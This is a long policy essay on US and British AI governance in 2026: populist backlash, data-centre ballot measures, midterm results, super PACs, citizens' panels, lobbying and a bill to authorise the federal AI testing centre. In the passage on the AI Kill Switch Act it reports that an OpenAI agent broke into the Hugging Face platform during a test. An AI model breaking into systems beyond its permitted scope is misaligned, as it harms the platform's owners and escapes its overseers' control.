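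It is less clear that safety advocates lost anything. Leicht thinks Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have turned against the AI industry anyway, because doing so fits their case against large corporations. If so, the environmental groups would have written much the same bill without safety advocates, and Sanders might not have mentioned survival. Leicht's alternative was to give left-wing politicians better ideas beforehand about AI, workers and redistribution. That seems sensible, but it assumes they would have chosen a careful proposal over a popular one.

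In the spring, Leicht judged the bill's chances close to nil, and most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. On 17 November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Any bill would still need approval from the Senate and from a president who opposes it. But within eight months popular anger had won a fringe proposal support among the leaders of a major party, which none of the insiders' proposals for frontier models had achieved.

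### Manufactured support and blame for radicals

Leicht expects opponents to dismiss organised public support as fake. He thinks the campaign against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws worked because senators believed the anger was real. If safety funders had spent the previous year building groups on the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have used that funding to discredit the phone calls to senators. Trump's officials were already watching who paid for AI safety advocacy.

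Looking manufactured is a serious problem for a movement that begins with a grant. But insiders who stayed out of mass politics also came under suspicion because of their donors, as the stories about Open Philanthropy's support for RAND and the Horizon fellows showed. The remedy is probably to work with groups that existed before the money arrived. A union that has represented office workers for decades does not look manufactured when it asks for limits on AI at work.

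Leicht suggests something similar. He would support separate groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, the youth organisation that helped sponsor SB 1047 and has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Artists could campaign on copyright and unions on work. Such groups are less likely to drift, and a mistake by one would do less damage to the others. This is still public mobilization, so he and people like McCoy mostly disagree about whether one broad movement should speak for AI safety. That is a narrower disagreement than the title *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* suggests.

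Leicht also worries that the public will blame moderate organisations for what radicals do. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates if people see the two as clearly separate, but AI safety groups share funders, conferences and staff. On 10 April 2026, after Leicht wrote this, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public online chat over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Fear of such blame can also limit an organisation. Before the attack, the Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after just over two weeks because he had told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman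 later said he regretted the words.

It is unclear whether the attack damaged safety policy. The White House kept drafting its order on testing frontier models, and when Trump cancelled the signing in May, he cited regulation and China. Transformer's reporter argues that an organised movement makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something else to do. As evidence, the reporter points to decades of climate activism in which oil executives faced little violence. That is plausible, but a larger movement might also reach more people who are prepared to be violent.

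### Policy that follows the economy

In his later essay, Leicht argues that once AI becomes a leading political issue, the state of the economy will decide AI policy. If unemployment rises for any reason, voters will blame AI and politicians will promise to restrain it. If the economy does well, interest will fade. The risks he takes most seriously, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, are unlikely to affect household budgets until it is too late.

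Data centres show how politicians could satisfy public pressure over AI without reducing catastrophic risk. Anger about electricity prices helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025, the Los Angeles Times reports. In March 2026 Trump asked technology companies to commit to generating their own power, saying they needed "some PR help". If the companies do so, electricity bills may fall and opposition to data centres may weaken while the models inside them become more dangerous.

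But this danger also exists without mass politics. Biden's officials wrote his executive order on AI while AI was a fairly minor concern for voters, and the next administration still revoked it. Policy made quietly depends less on inflation figures and more on the opinions of whoever advises the president.

### Bargaining out of sight

Leicht would keep technical questions in "Secret Congress", a term Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias popularised in 2021 for the large amount of bipartisan lawmaking that gets little attention. A Republican who works with Democrats on an obscure bill loses nothing. Once the bill is famous, each party wants to deny the other a victory, and a member of Congress who compromises can lose the next primary election.

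A 2008 study of Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, by the political scientist Frances Lee, found that senators were more likely to divide along party lines when the president had taken up an issue, even when the issue had little to do with the usual disagreements between left and right. Congress has passed substantial laws with little publicity, such as the 2020 ban on most surprise medical bills. A 2022 requirement that agencies publish inventories of their AI systems passed as part of a defence bill, and no later government has removed it.

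These successes don't show that secrecy caused the agreement. Bills on which the parties already agree attract less news coverage, because there is no fight to report. Lee's findings concern presidential attention, which is only one kind of publicity. The AI inventories were also cheap, and Leicht argued in 2025, writing about safety rules, that costly policies don't survive in Secret Congress because one side can always gain by starting a public fight over them. His later plan to settle frontier regulation quietly depends on those rules having become cheaper, or on both sides choosing not to start such a fight.

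Measures that safety advocates fear can also pass quietly. In 2025, for example, the House approved a clause blocking state AI laws, and publicity later stopped it.

### Stopping bad measures and writing good ones

Leicht uses the defeat of that clause as an example of what public attention does well. The clause's opponents wanted different things, but until the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it, they only had to agree to oppose it. The coalition began to divide when the question became what Congress should do instead.

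Public attention may also help good laws pass when the harm is easy to describe, as with Minnesota's and the EU's bans on fake sexual images. A rule for when a laboratory must delay a model because of its cyberattack skills is much harder to explain to the public. Leicht's concession therefore holds better for frontier models than for AI policy in general.

Leicht underrates how much the public's ability to say "no" can help a policy last. Insiders could write a technical statute, and a public that understood only its purpose could still oppose repeal, because repeal is a yes-or-no question. Public opposition would not have saved Biden's order, because Trump could revoke it without a vote by legislators. It would also do little to stop amendments like the one that weakened New York's law, because few voters would read them.

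### Can insiders bargain without a threat?

Suppose an AI lab's managers believe a harsh safety law would cost them $10 billion. They think the chance of such a law is 20% if they refuse to compromise and 5% if they accept a moderate rule now. Compromise then lowers their expected loss by $1.5 billion (15% of $10 billion), so they should accept any rule that costs less than that. If nobody is campaigning for a harsh law, the chance is close to zero either way, and they have no reason to accept anything. The same is true if campaigners would push just as hard after a compromise, because accepting the moderate rule would not make the harsh law less likely.

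So insiders need a public threat that is believable and that a fair settlement would reduce. Leicht accepts the need for a threat and advises safety advocates to use the prospect of populist anger to make companies compromise early. He warns companies that refusing will bring much worse regulation later. But he also suggests that both sides spend money to keep AI out of political debate, and if that worked too well, the companies would stop worrying about public anger. He would reply that AI will become a major issue anyway, so the two sides are only delaying this. His distrust of a large movement also makes sense, since its leaders might not be able to call it off once they had a deal.

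Britain shows how weak insiders can be when ministers don't fear losing votes. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology ministry, industry voices outnumbered others by nearly nine to one. The comparison is unfair to ControlAI, which concentrated on backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills to introduce. They have not introduced the binding rules that Labour promised, despite the poll majorities and the signatures. In March 2026, 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency, but it had not reached a vote in the Commons by May.

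Safety advocates in the United States did not have to create the public anger that now exists, but it helps them only if companies must deal with them to calm it. A company that pays for its own power stations can satisfy many of the people protesting against its data centre without agreeing to any tests of its models. Advocates who stay out of the coalition will have little influence over what it settles for, which is the best practical argument for joining it, even if Leicht is right that they could never control it.

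### Should the rule last at all?

If the right safety rules keep changing, advocates who worry about durability should want the law to preserve the duty to test dangerous models, and an office with the power to enforce it, while letting officials revise the thresholds. Britain's climate law works roughly this way.

Each revision of a rule gives companies another chance to weaken it. In Colorado, New York and Brussels, officials had good reasons to reconsider details, and companies obtained delays or lighter duties in the process. An expert body can defend technical details better than a mass movement can, if it has its own budget and publishes its reasons. It is more likely to keep its budget and continue publishing if politicians expect voters to notice when either stops.

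## Did the 2026 US midterm elections give lawmakers a mandate on AI?

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues put the margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They also count 30 Democratic governors, the party's first majority of governorships since 2011.

Observers disagree about whether the elections gave lawmakers a mandate on AI. Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given them one, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026) report that some members of Congress agree. But Franzen (*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026) sees "no single Democratic AI mandate", because Democrats won seven Senate seats from Republicans with very different candidates in very different states. Edwards-Levy (*Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*,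 2026) describes Democratic voters as united against Trump but split over which issues matter most.

### Two polls that seem to disagree

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

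Both numbers can be right because the questions differed. The exit poll asked voters to rate each factor separately, so a voter could call five things crucial. Cygnal asked what drove the vote, with AI as one option among several. For example, 23 of 100 voters might call data centres crucial, but if 22 of them name prices or Trump as the one thing that decided their vote, AI gets 1%.

The exit poll included both kinds of question. When voters had to pick one top issue from a list, they put the economy first and democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

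The subject of the question matters too. Some reports say the exit poll asked about "AI and data centers", while others say it asked only about data centres. A woman whose electricity bill has doubled might call data centres crucial in the exit poll and then choose "cost of living" from Cygnal's list. Cygnal's 1% would not include her, though a data centre may be part of the reason she is angry. People like her are included in the exit poll's 56%, and they may have no opinion about AI models at all.

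Neither question shows whether the issue changed anyone's vote. A lifelong Democrat can sincerely call data centres crucial and still vote as she always does. Cygnal's question comes closer to the test Dahl borrowed from Kelley, which asks whether voters chose a candidate because of a policy. By that test, 1% is far short of a mandate. Buchanan works for the party that lost, so he has a reason to play down an issue that hurt it, but other polling supports his ranking. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

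The NBC and CBS results should not count as two polls that confirm each other. A single company, SSRS, ran the 2025 exit polling for ABC, AP, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC (CBS News, 2025). If that arrangement continued in 2026, NBC and CBS were reporting the same set of answers.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Another published figure is 57%. Networks revise exit polls after election night, which may explain the gap. Reportedly, 43% trusted neither party to handle AI. If that is right, many people voted for Democrats without expecting them to get AI policy right.

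Voters had reasons other than AI for voting as they did. About four in ten told the AP poll they wanted to express opposition to Trump, and CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on him. Most voters disliked his tariffs, thought his immigration enforcement had gone too far and opposed his military action against Iran. Just over half also had an unfavourable view of the Democrats.

Cygnal's poll is better evidence of a mandate than the exit poll. Asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. That shows support for tough action, even though almost nobody in the same survey voted because of AI. But it doesn't show whether voters want lawmakers to require audits, ban data centres or tax the companies.

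### Data centres on the ballot

Local voters were much more specific. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local contests that day and finds that opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers. In the remaining contest, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposal to require reviews of certain developments.

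Ohio had 21 of the contests, and opponents of data centres won them all. In Wilmington, voters rejected four zoning changes, each by about 80%. Eleven of the Ohio measures were bans, which averaged about 73% of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. In Piqua, voters banned data centres by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta.

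Local ballot measures on data centers mobilized the public. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, looked at 38 measures in September and found that citizens' petitions had put 31 of them on the ballot, which required volunteers to knock on doors. Nine of the 38 were advisory, so their results were not legally binding.

The 40 wins somewhat overstate national opposition to data centres, because people organise petitions where they are already angry. But 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community, and CBS found that most Republicans would too. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Newsweek's panel that the parties differed little in the places that passed restrictions.

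The campaign also changed policy before anyone voted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development". In September he ordered regulators to stop issuing data centre permits until they had audited the electricity grid, according to Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026). His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this an "election year pause", promised a proper moratorium and beat him 57% to 41%. Both candidates by then supported some kind of pause, so her victory is weaker evidence of the issue's political influence than his change of mind. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state still issued some permits after his announcement, so a politician who gives in to electoral pressure may still deliver little.

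Campaigners in Ohio don't trust their new governor, Amy Acton, to do much either. She proposes a conditional moratorium, under which new data centres must pay all their utility costs, use union labour and be built on old industrial land. An organiser of Conserve Ohio said in WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) that "conditional" was "political doublespeak". His group wants to put a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts into the state constitution, where a new governor could not simply drop it. It had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November. An amendment needs valid signatures equal to 10% of the votes in the last governor's race, so high turnout raised the requirement from 413,387 to more than 459,000.

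### What a vote against a data centre says about testing models

A ban in Piqua does not change what an AI company must do before it releases a model. The company can build elsewhere and train the same model. Projects already under construction in Ohio will mostly go ahead.

Most voters weren't thinking about dangerous models either. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists their reasons as electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about projects. Angela Huffman, who helped lead the opposition in Upper Sandusky, said she does not oppose AI in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). She objected that developers got tax breaks while residents got little chance to speak.

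Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. He has an interest in that reading, but Buchanan has none and heard something similar in focus groups. Participants called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that the world was spinning out of their control. These people were worried about AI, but CAISSI doesn't test for surveillance or job losses.

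Of the residents' complaints, the one about secrecy applies best to AI testing policy. Residents who objected that officials had negotiated with a developer in secret would have the same objection to a testing framework that the White House settled with the companies and won't publish. But a vote on a building near their homes doesn't show whether they would vote against a senator for blocking model tests. The Ohio results fit well with Leicht's warning that popular anger about AI would focus on household costs rather than catastrophic risk.

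### The rival super PACs

Super PACs are political funds that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs backed opposing AI policies. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, wants stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. NDTV Profit reported both networks' results.

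| Network | Spending | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had said or done little about AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a count in The Intercept that found only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. The networks spent most heavily in the spring primaries, when few people vote and unknown candidates need advertising.

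Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost in June despite the larger sum spent for him, but he thinks the spending helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

In November, Leading the Future's network and an allied fund spent more than $4 million supporting Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, which she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that several Republicans backed by Public First's network also lost. Republicans did badly whichever AI network supported them, which suggests their party mattered more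 than their donors.

The election brought experienced AI legislators to Washington. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's original AI Act. Rutinel made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign, so he has a better claim than most to a mandate on the subject, though only from voters in Colorado's 8th district.

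### Investigations and a caucus

From January, Democrats will chair the committees that can demand documents and call witnesses. Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas they will issue. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, the government's chip export decisions and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance.

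Committees can do this without Trump's signature, and it could quickly make existing policy more accountable. A committee could ask for the unpublished testing framework, or for CAISI's assessments of particular models, which Congress was already asking about in August. Officials may refuse, and the courts can take years to settle the dispute. Even so, members of Congress would be asking questions in public that until now only journalists and advocacy groups have asked.

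Democrats have yet to agree on who will be in charge of AI policy. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, would not rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the party leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea.

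House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer lead it with Republican Nathaniel Moran. As an informal group, it cannot pass bills or issue subpoenas. It plans to help write legislation, and to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened when an AI system fails. It is mostly an insiders' project, though the election gives its members a reason to publicize their involvement.

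### A stronger bill with one party behind it

Before the election, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a bargain in which companies would accept federal rules in return for limits on state ones. It appeared in their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, and then in the FRONTIER Act.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. Her new version would let stricter state laws stand and widen the duty to report safety incidents. Companies would also face disclosure rules and audits if they work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop the next generation of AI largely without people. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

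The election has made the proposal stronger and less bipartisan, and the two changes are connected. Companies wanted the original deal because it gave them one national standard. If New York and California can keep stricter rules, companies gain less by accepting federal audits, and Obernolte has less to show other Republicans. Democrats also need the deal less than before, because a stalemate in Washington leaves the states free to legislate, and Democrats have just taken full control of six more state governments.

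But a big House majority isn't enough to pass a law. The table covers the case where every member votes, all Democrats support the bill and Democrats hold 259 House seats.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Trahan therefore needs Obernolte at every step after the first. Trump would probably veto a bill that left stricter state laws standing, since his December 2025 order aimed to get rid of them. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defence bill, and within ten days both chambers overrode him with large majorities from both parties. That is a good reason to put AI rules in a defence bill, but Republicans would have to want them there, so Trahan would still need Obernolte.

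The rewrite may be an opening offer. Trahan could pass the stronger version in the House in 2027 and then trade some of it for Republican votes in the Senate. If so, the election will probably have strengthened the final law, but by less than her current text suggests. She will have to reintroduce the bill anyway, because it lapses when this Congress ends in January.

A law that one party passes alone can still last, which is consistent with Maltzman and Shipan's finding that unified majorities write more durable laws. No Republican voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and Republicans campaigned for years on repealing it. In 2017, when they controlled Congress and the presidency, repeal failed by one vote in the Senate, partly because millions of people had health insurance through the law and spoke out to defend it. But audits of frontier models don't give people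 a direct benefit like health insurance, and few voters would notice if the audits stopped. A one-party AI law would have to rely on its legal protection and on support from any hospitals, utilities and auditors that had come to depend on it.

Until Congress passes a law on frontier models, Trump's June 2026 order and the September accord remain federal policy, and he can change either as he likes. The 2028 presidential election will decide who inherits that power, and Leading the Future has said it will keep spending in that campaign. If Trump vetoes a testing bill before then, the companies will avoid its requirements for at least another two years, but voters will know how nearly every member of Congress voted on testing frontier models, which they did not know in 2026.

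## Can AI policy gain public authority without a mass movement?

Voters in Ohio could decide on a data centre near their homes, but nobody has put the testing of frontier models to a vote, and no campaign is close to being large enough to force one. Officials, companies and advocates have tried smaller ways to give AI policy public authority, meaning a recognised claim to act for people who never mobilised for it. They have asked a few dozen citizens to study AI, won over legislators one at a time, worked through unions and youth groups, and tried to write the federal testing centre into law.

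### Panels chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly works rather like a jury. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, then draw a group from those who accept so that it matches the population in age, sex, education and region. Members read briefings, question experts and campaigners, talk in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. Most people ignore the invitation, so a group can match the census and still have an unusually high share of people willing to spend weekends on policy.

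Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Sixty residents met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April 2024, heard from specialists and wrote recommendations for Europe's approach to AI. The panel could not have changed the AI Act, because the European Parliament approved it in March, before the panel had finished. The residents gave their recommendations to the Belgian government, which had not promised to adopt any. It is hard to trace any later European rule to those recommendations.

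In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that promote such panels, offer a scale for judging cases like this, called Democracy Levels. They modelled it on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, and it tracks how much power a company or government has handed over.

| Level | What the public process does | Who has the final say |
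|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company or government |
| L1 | Gives advice when asked | The company or government |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | The company or government, which can amend or veto it only by a method fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The public process, unless the decision proves unworkable |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions, starting automatically when a set condition is met | The public process |
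| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | The public process, under checks and balances |

Belgium's panel was at L1, and so was the best-known experiment by an AI company. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic merged duplicates, reworded some rules and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the rules to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise would have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would accept or reject people's proposals.

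The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, argues that exercises like this are superficial. It cites rules such as "AI should be more convenient" as a sign that the organisers told participants too little about the exercise. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public views on how its models should behave. The institute objects that the teams could only advise while OpenAI kept the power, and compares the programme to market research.

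The complaint about power is correct, because none of these consultations could have delayed a release. But if a company publishes the advice it receives, outsiders can see which parts it ignored and can criticise it more easily. Anthropic published the public's rules, and about half of the ideas in them overlapped with those in its own rules.

Companies have occasionally given up the final say. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but its opinions on Meta's general policies are only advisory. Its members are experts, not a representative sample of the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they too only advise the company on policy.

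The consultation by Trump's Super Intelligence Force may not reach even L1, because officials choose whom to hear. Ovadya and colleagues count a process as democratic only if participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage.

They do not say which level is right for a given decision, but they think the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision harms or benefits outsiders, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when enough is at stake to make it worthwhile. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before its release. A panel could not examine every model, but it could set the acceptable risk in advance, which is the kind of judgment Dahl would not leave to experts.

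Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes a similar division of labour, in which the public would choose values and priorities and experts would turn them into workable rules. Rose, who worked on public consultations at Meta, would leave matters "beyond public view", such as national security, to the experts. This exception is large because the American government treats the testing of frontier models mainly as a matter of national security.

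Lafont objects to giving a panel the final say, just as she objects to blind deference to experts. Everyone else would have to obey sixty strangers whom they could not vote out and who had learned things the rest of the population had not. She would use panels to provoke public debate instead. By her standard, moving from L2 to L3 could make a policy less legitimate. For frontier models, L2 looks like the best compromise, since elected officials could overrule the panel but would have to do so openly.

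Citizens' panels do less to make policy last. Ireland is often cited as a success. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum. A later government would have to reckon with that vote rather than the assembly. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention unfiltered, but his government then dropped or weakened many of them. By then the members had gone home, and they had no organisation that could punish him politically.

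Rose also claims that public input rebuilds trust, citing a rise in Taiwanese trust in government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, after the country adopted new digital consultation tools. But Taiwan elected a different party in 2016 and handled the first year of the pandemic unusually well, and either could explain much of the rise.

### Winning over legislators one at a time

ControlAI's staff in Britain ask each politician they brief for a public signature. lgonza reports that by May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office, and 125 politicians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in Britain and abroad by March 2026, and its work in Canada had led to parliamentary hearings.

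No British law has followed so far, but the signatures helped produce two debates in the House of Lords and the amendment on emergency shutdowns, which ControlAI helped draft. The amendment would also require ministers to report on possible causes of an AI emergency, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI has also written a full bill, and says in its *Campaign Statement* that it presented the draft to the Prime Minister's office. Ahmed (2026) reported in July, in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading the campaign there.

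A campaign can gather supporters for years without changing the law. Zero Hour, a climate campaign with more than 75,000 registered supporters, won the support of 246 British politicians in about five and a half years, but its Climate and Nature Bill has not passed.

One committed legislator in a strong position may matter more. lgonza found that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI when ControlAI began. In July 2026 Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, and he wants the bill passed before this Congress ends,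 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

But the bill also shows that conviction is not enough without technical care. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others, but the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

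Public declarations are more legitimate than private advice because voters can look up whether their MP signed and ask why. ControlAI's statement also asks the government to deliver "its promise" of binding regulation, which refers to Labour's manifesto. If winning an election gives a party a mandate for what it explicitly promised, the signatories are asking ministers to act on that mandate.

That argument does not extend to what ControlAI asks for now. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) reports that the group's later conversations turned to the case for prohibiting superintelligence. The statement MPs signed does not mention a prohibition, and neither did Labour's manifesto. An MP who signed in 2025 agreed to regulation of powerful models and should not be counted as supporting a ban.

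About half of the Westminster signatories on ControlAI's list sit in the House of Lords. Nobody elected them, so they add little to the claim that the public wants the policy. But their support is more durable, because they will keep their seats at the next election, when many MPs will lose theirs. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's list includes members of several parties, so heavy losses for one party would do less damage.

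### Groups with members of their own

Unions and youth groups can speak for a particular set of people without persuading the whole country. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, is the clearest AI case. Its members struck for 118 days in 2023, partly because they feared that studios would replace them with digital copies. The resulting contract required studios to get actors' consent for such copies and pay them. About 78% of voting members approved it, on a turnout of 38%.

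The union then took the issue to California's legislature. On 17 September 2024 Governor Newsom signed two laws it had wanted, one limiting contracts that let studios replace a performer with a digital copy and one protecting performers after their deaths. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk that the union had also supported. The union therefore won only on the bills about its members' own faces and voices, but the subject may not explain the difference, since SB 1047 also had much richer opponents.

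Encode's constituency is harder to define. It began in 2020 as a group of students opposing Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic estimates of whether a defendant was dangerous or likely to flee. About 56% of voters rejected it. The bail bond industry paid for most of the campaign against the measure, so Encode probably deserves only a little of the credit.

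SAG-AFTRA's members elect their leaders and vote on their contracts, while nobody under twenty-five voted for Encode to represent them. Encode's best reply is that many of the people it speaks for are too young to vote and will live with the results of AI policy longer than the legislators who write it. That is a good reason to listen to Encode, but it doesn't show that young people agree with its positions.

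These groups help a law last because they still exist after it passes. An actor whose studio copies her voice without permission can call her union, which has lawyers. Few people would notice a skipped test on a frontier model. The groups can also object when a bargain among insiders would harm them. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that labour groups were among the critics of the plan to suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan has since moved towards their position, though winning the election probably influenced her more than they did.

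### Writing the testing centre into law

Congress had not authorised the American testing centre in law by the beginning of December 2026. In 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, House and Senate committees each approved a bill to authorise it, and more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits urged Congress to do so. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended.

Obernolte tried again in June 2026 with the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee sent to the full House by 29 votes to none. In September he told Saxena that he might combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. On 24 November House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If they fail, somebody will have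 to reintroduce the Act in a House that Democrats control, though the unanimous committee vote suggests that it could still pass.

The sponsors agree on the centre but not yet on its budget. The committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, twice what the centre receives now. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because he could not say exactly how much the centre needed. Vedomosti reports that the package includes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that the centre could use more money, mainly to recruit testers, whom companies would pay far more, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

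Neither sum is guaranteed, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress would still decide each year how much to provide. A hostile majority could leave the centre authorised but unfunded.

The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is worth reading for what else it would make permanent, or nearly so. The committee later replaced the text, but described the changes as conforming and technical, so most of these terms probably survived:

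- The Commerce Department would have to maintain the centre, so a president could not abolish it by order.
- The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would choose the director, who would have no special protection from dismissal.
- The centre would have to publish its definition of a "covered frontier system" within 180 days.
- Testing would stay voluntary, and the centre could not regulate or enforce anything.
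- The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and could not reveal information from a company without its consent.
- No government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity.
- The whole section would expire five years after it became law.

The published definition would be more open than the classified test in Trump's June order, but the rest of the proposal would leave the centre exposed to much of what has already gone wrong. The White House could push out another director after four days, and the centre could continue to withhold its assessments of particular models. The director would have to consult AI developers before issuing standards, but would have no matching duty to consult the public.

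The committee also agreed by voice vote that the centre should study AI systems that do AI research on their own, a technical concern few voters have heard of. A proposal to add child safety assessments, which would have been far easier to explain to parents, was withdrawn. This is some evidence for Leicht's view that technical provisions do better when the public isn't paying attention.

### Rules that companies build into their work

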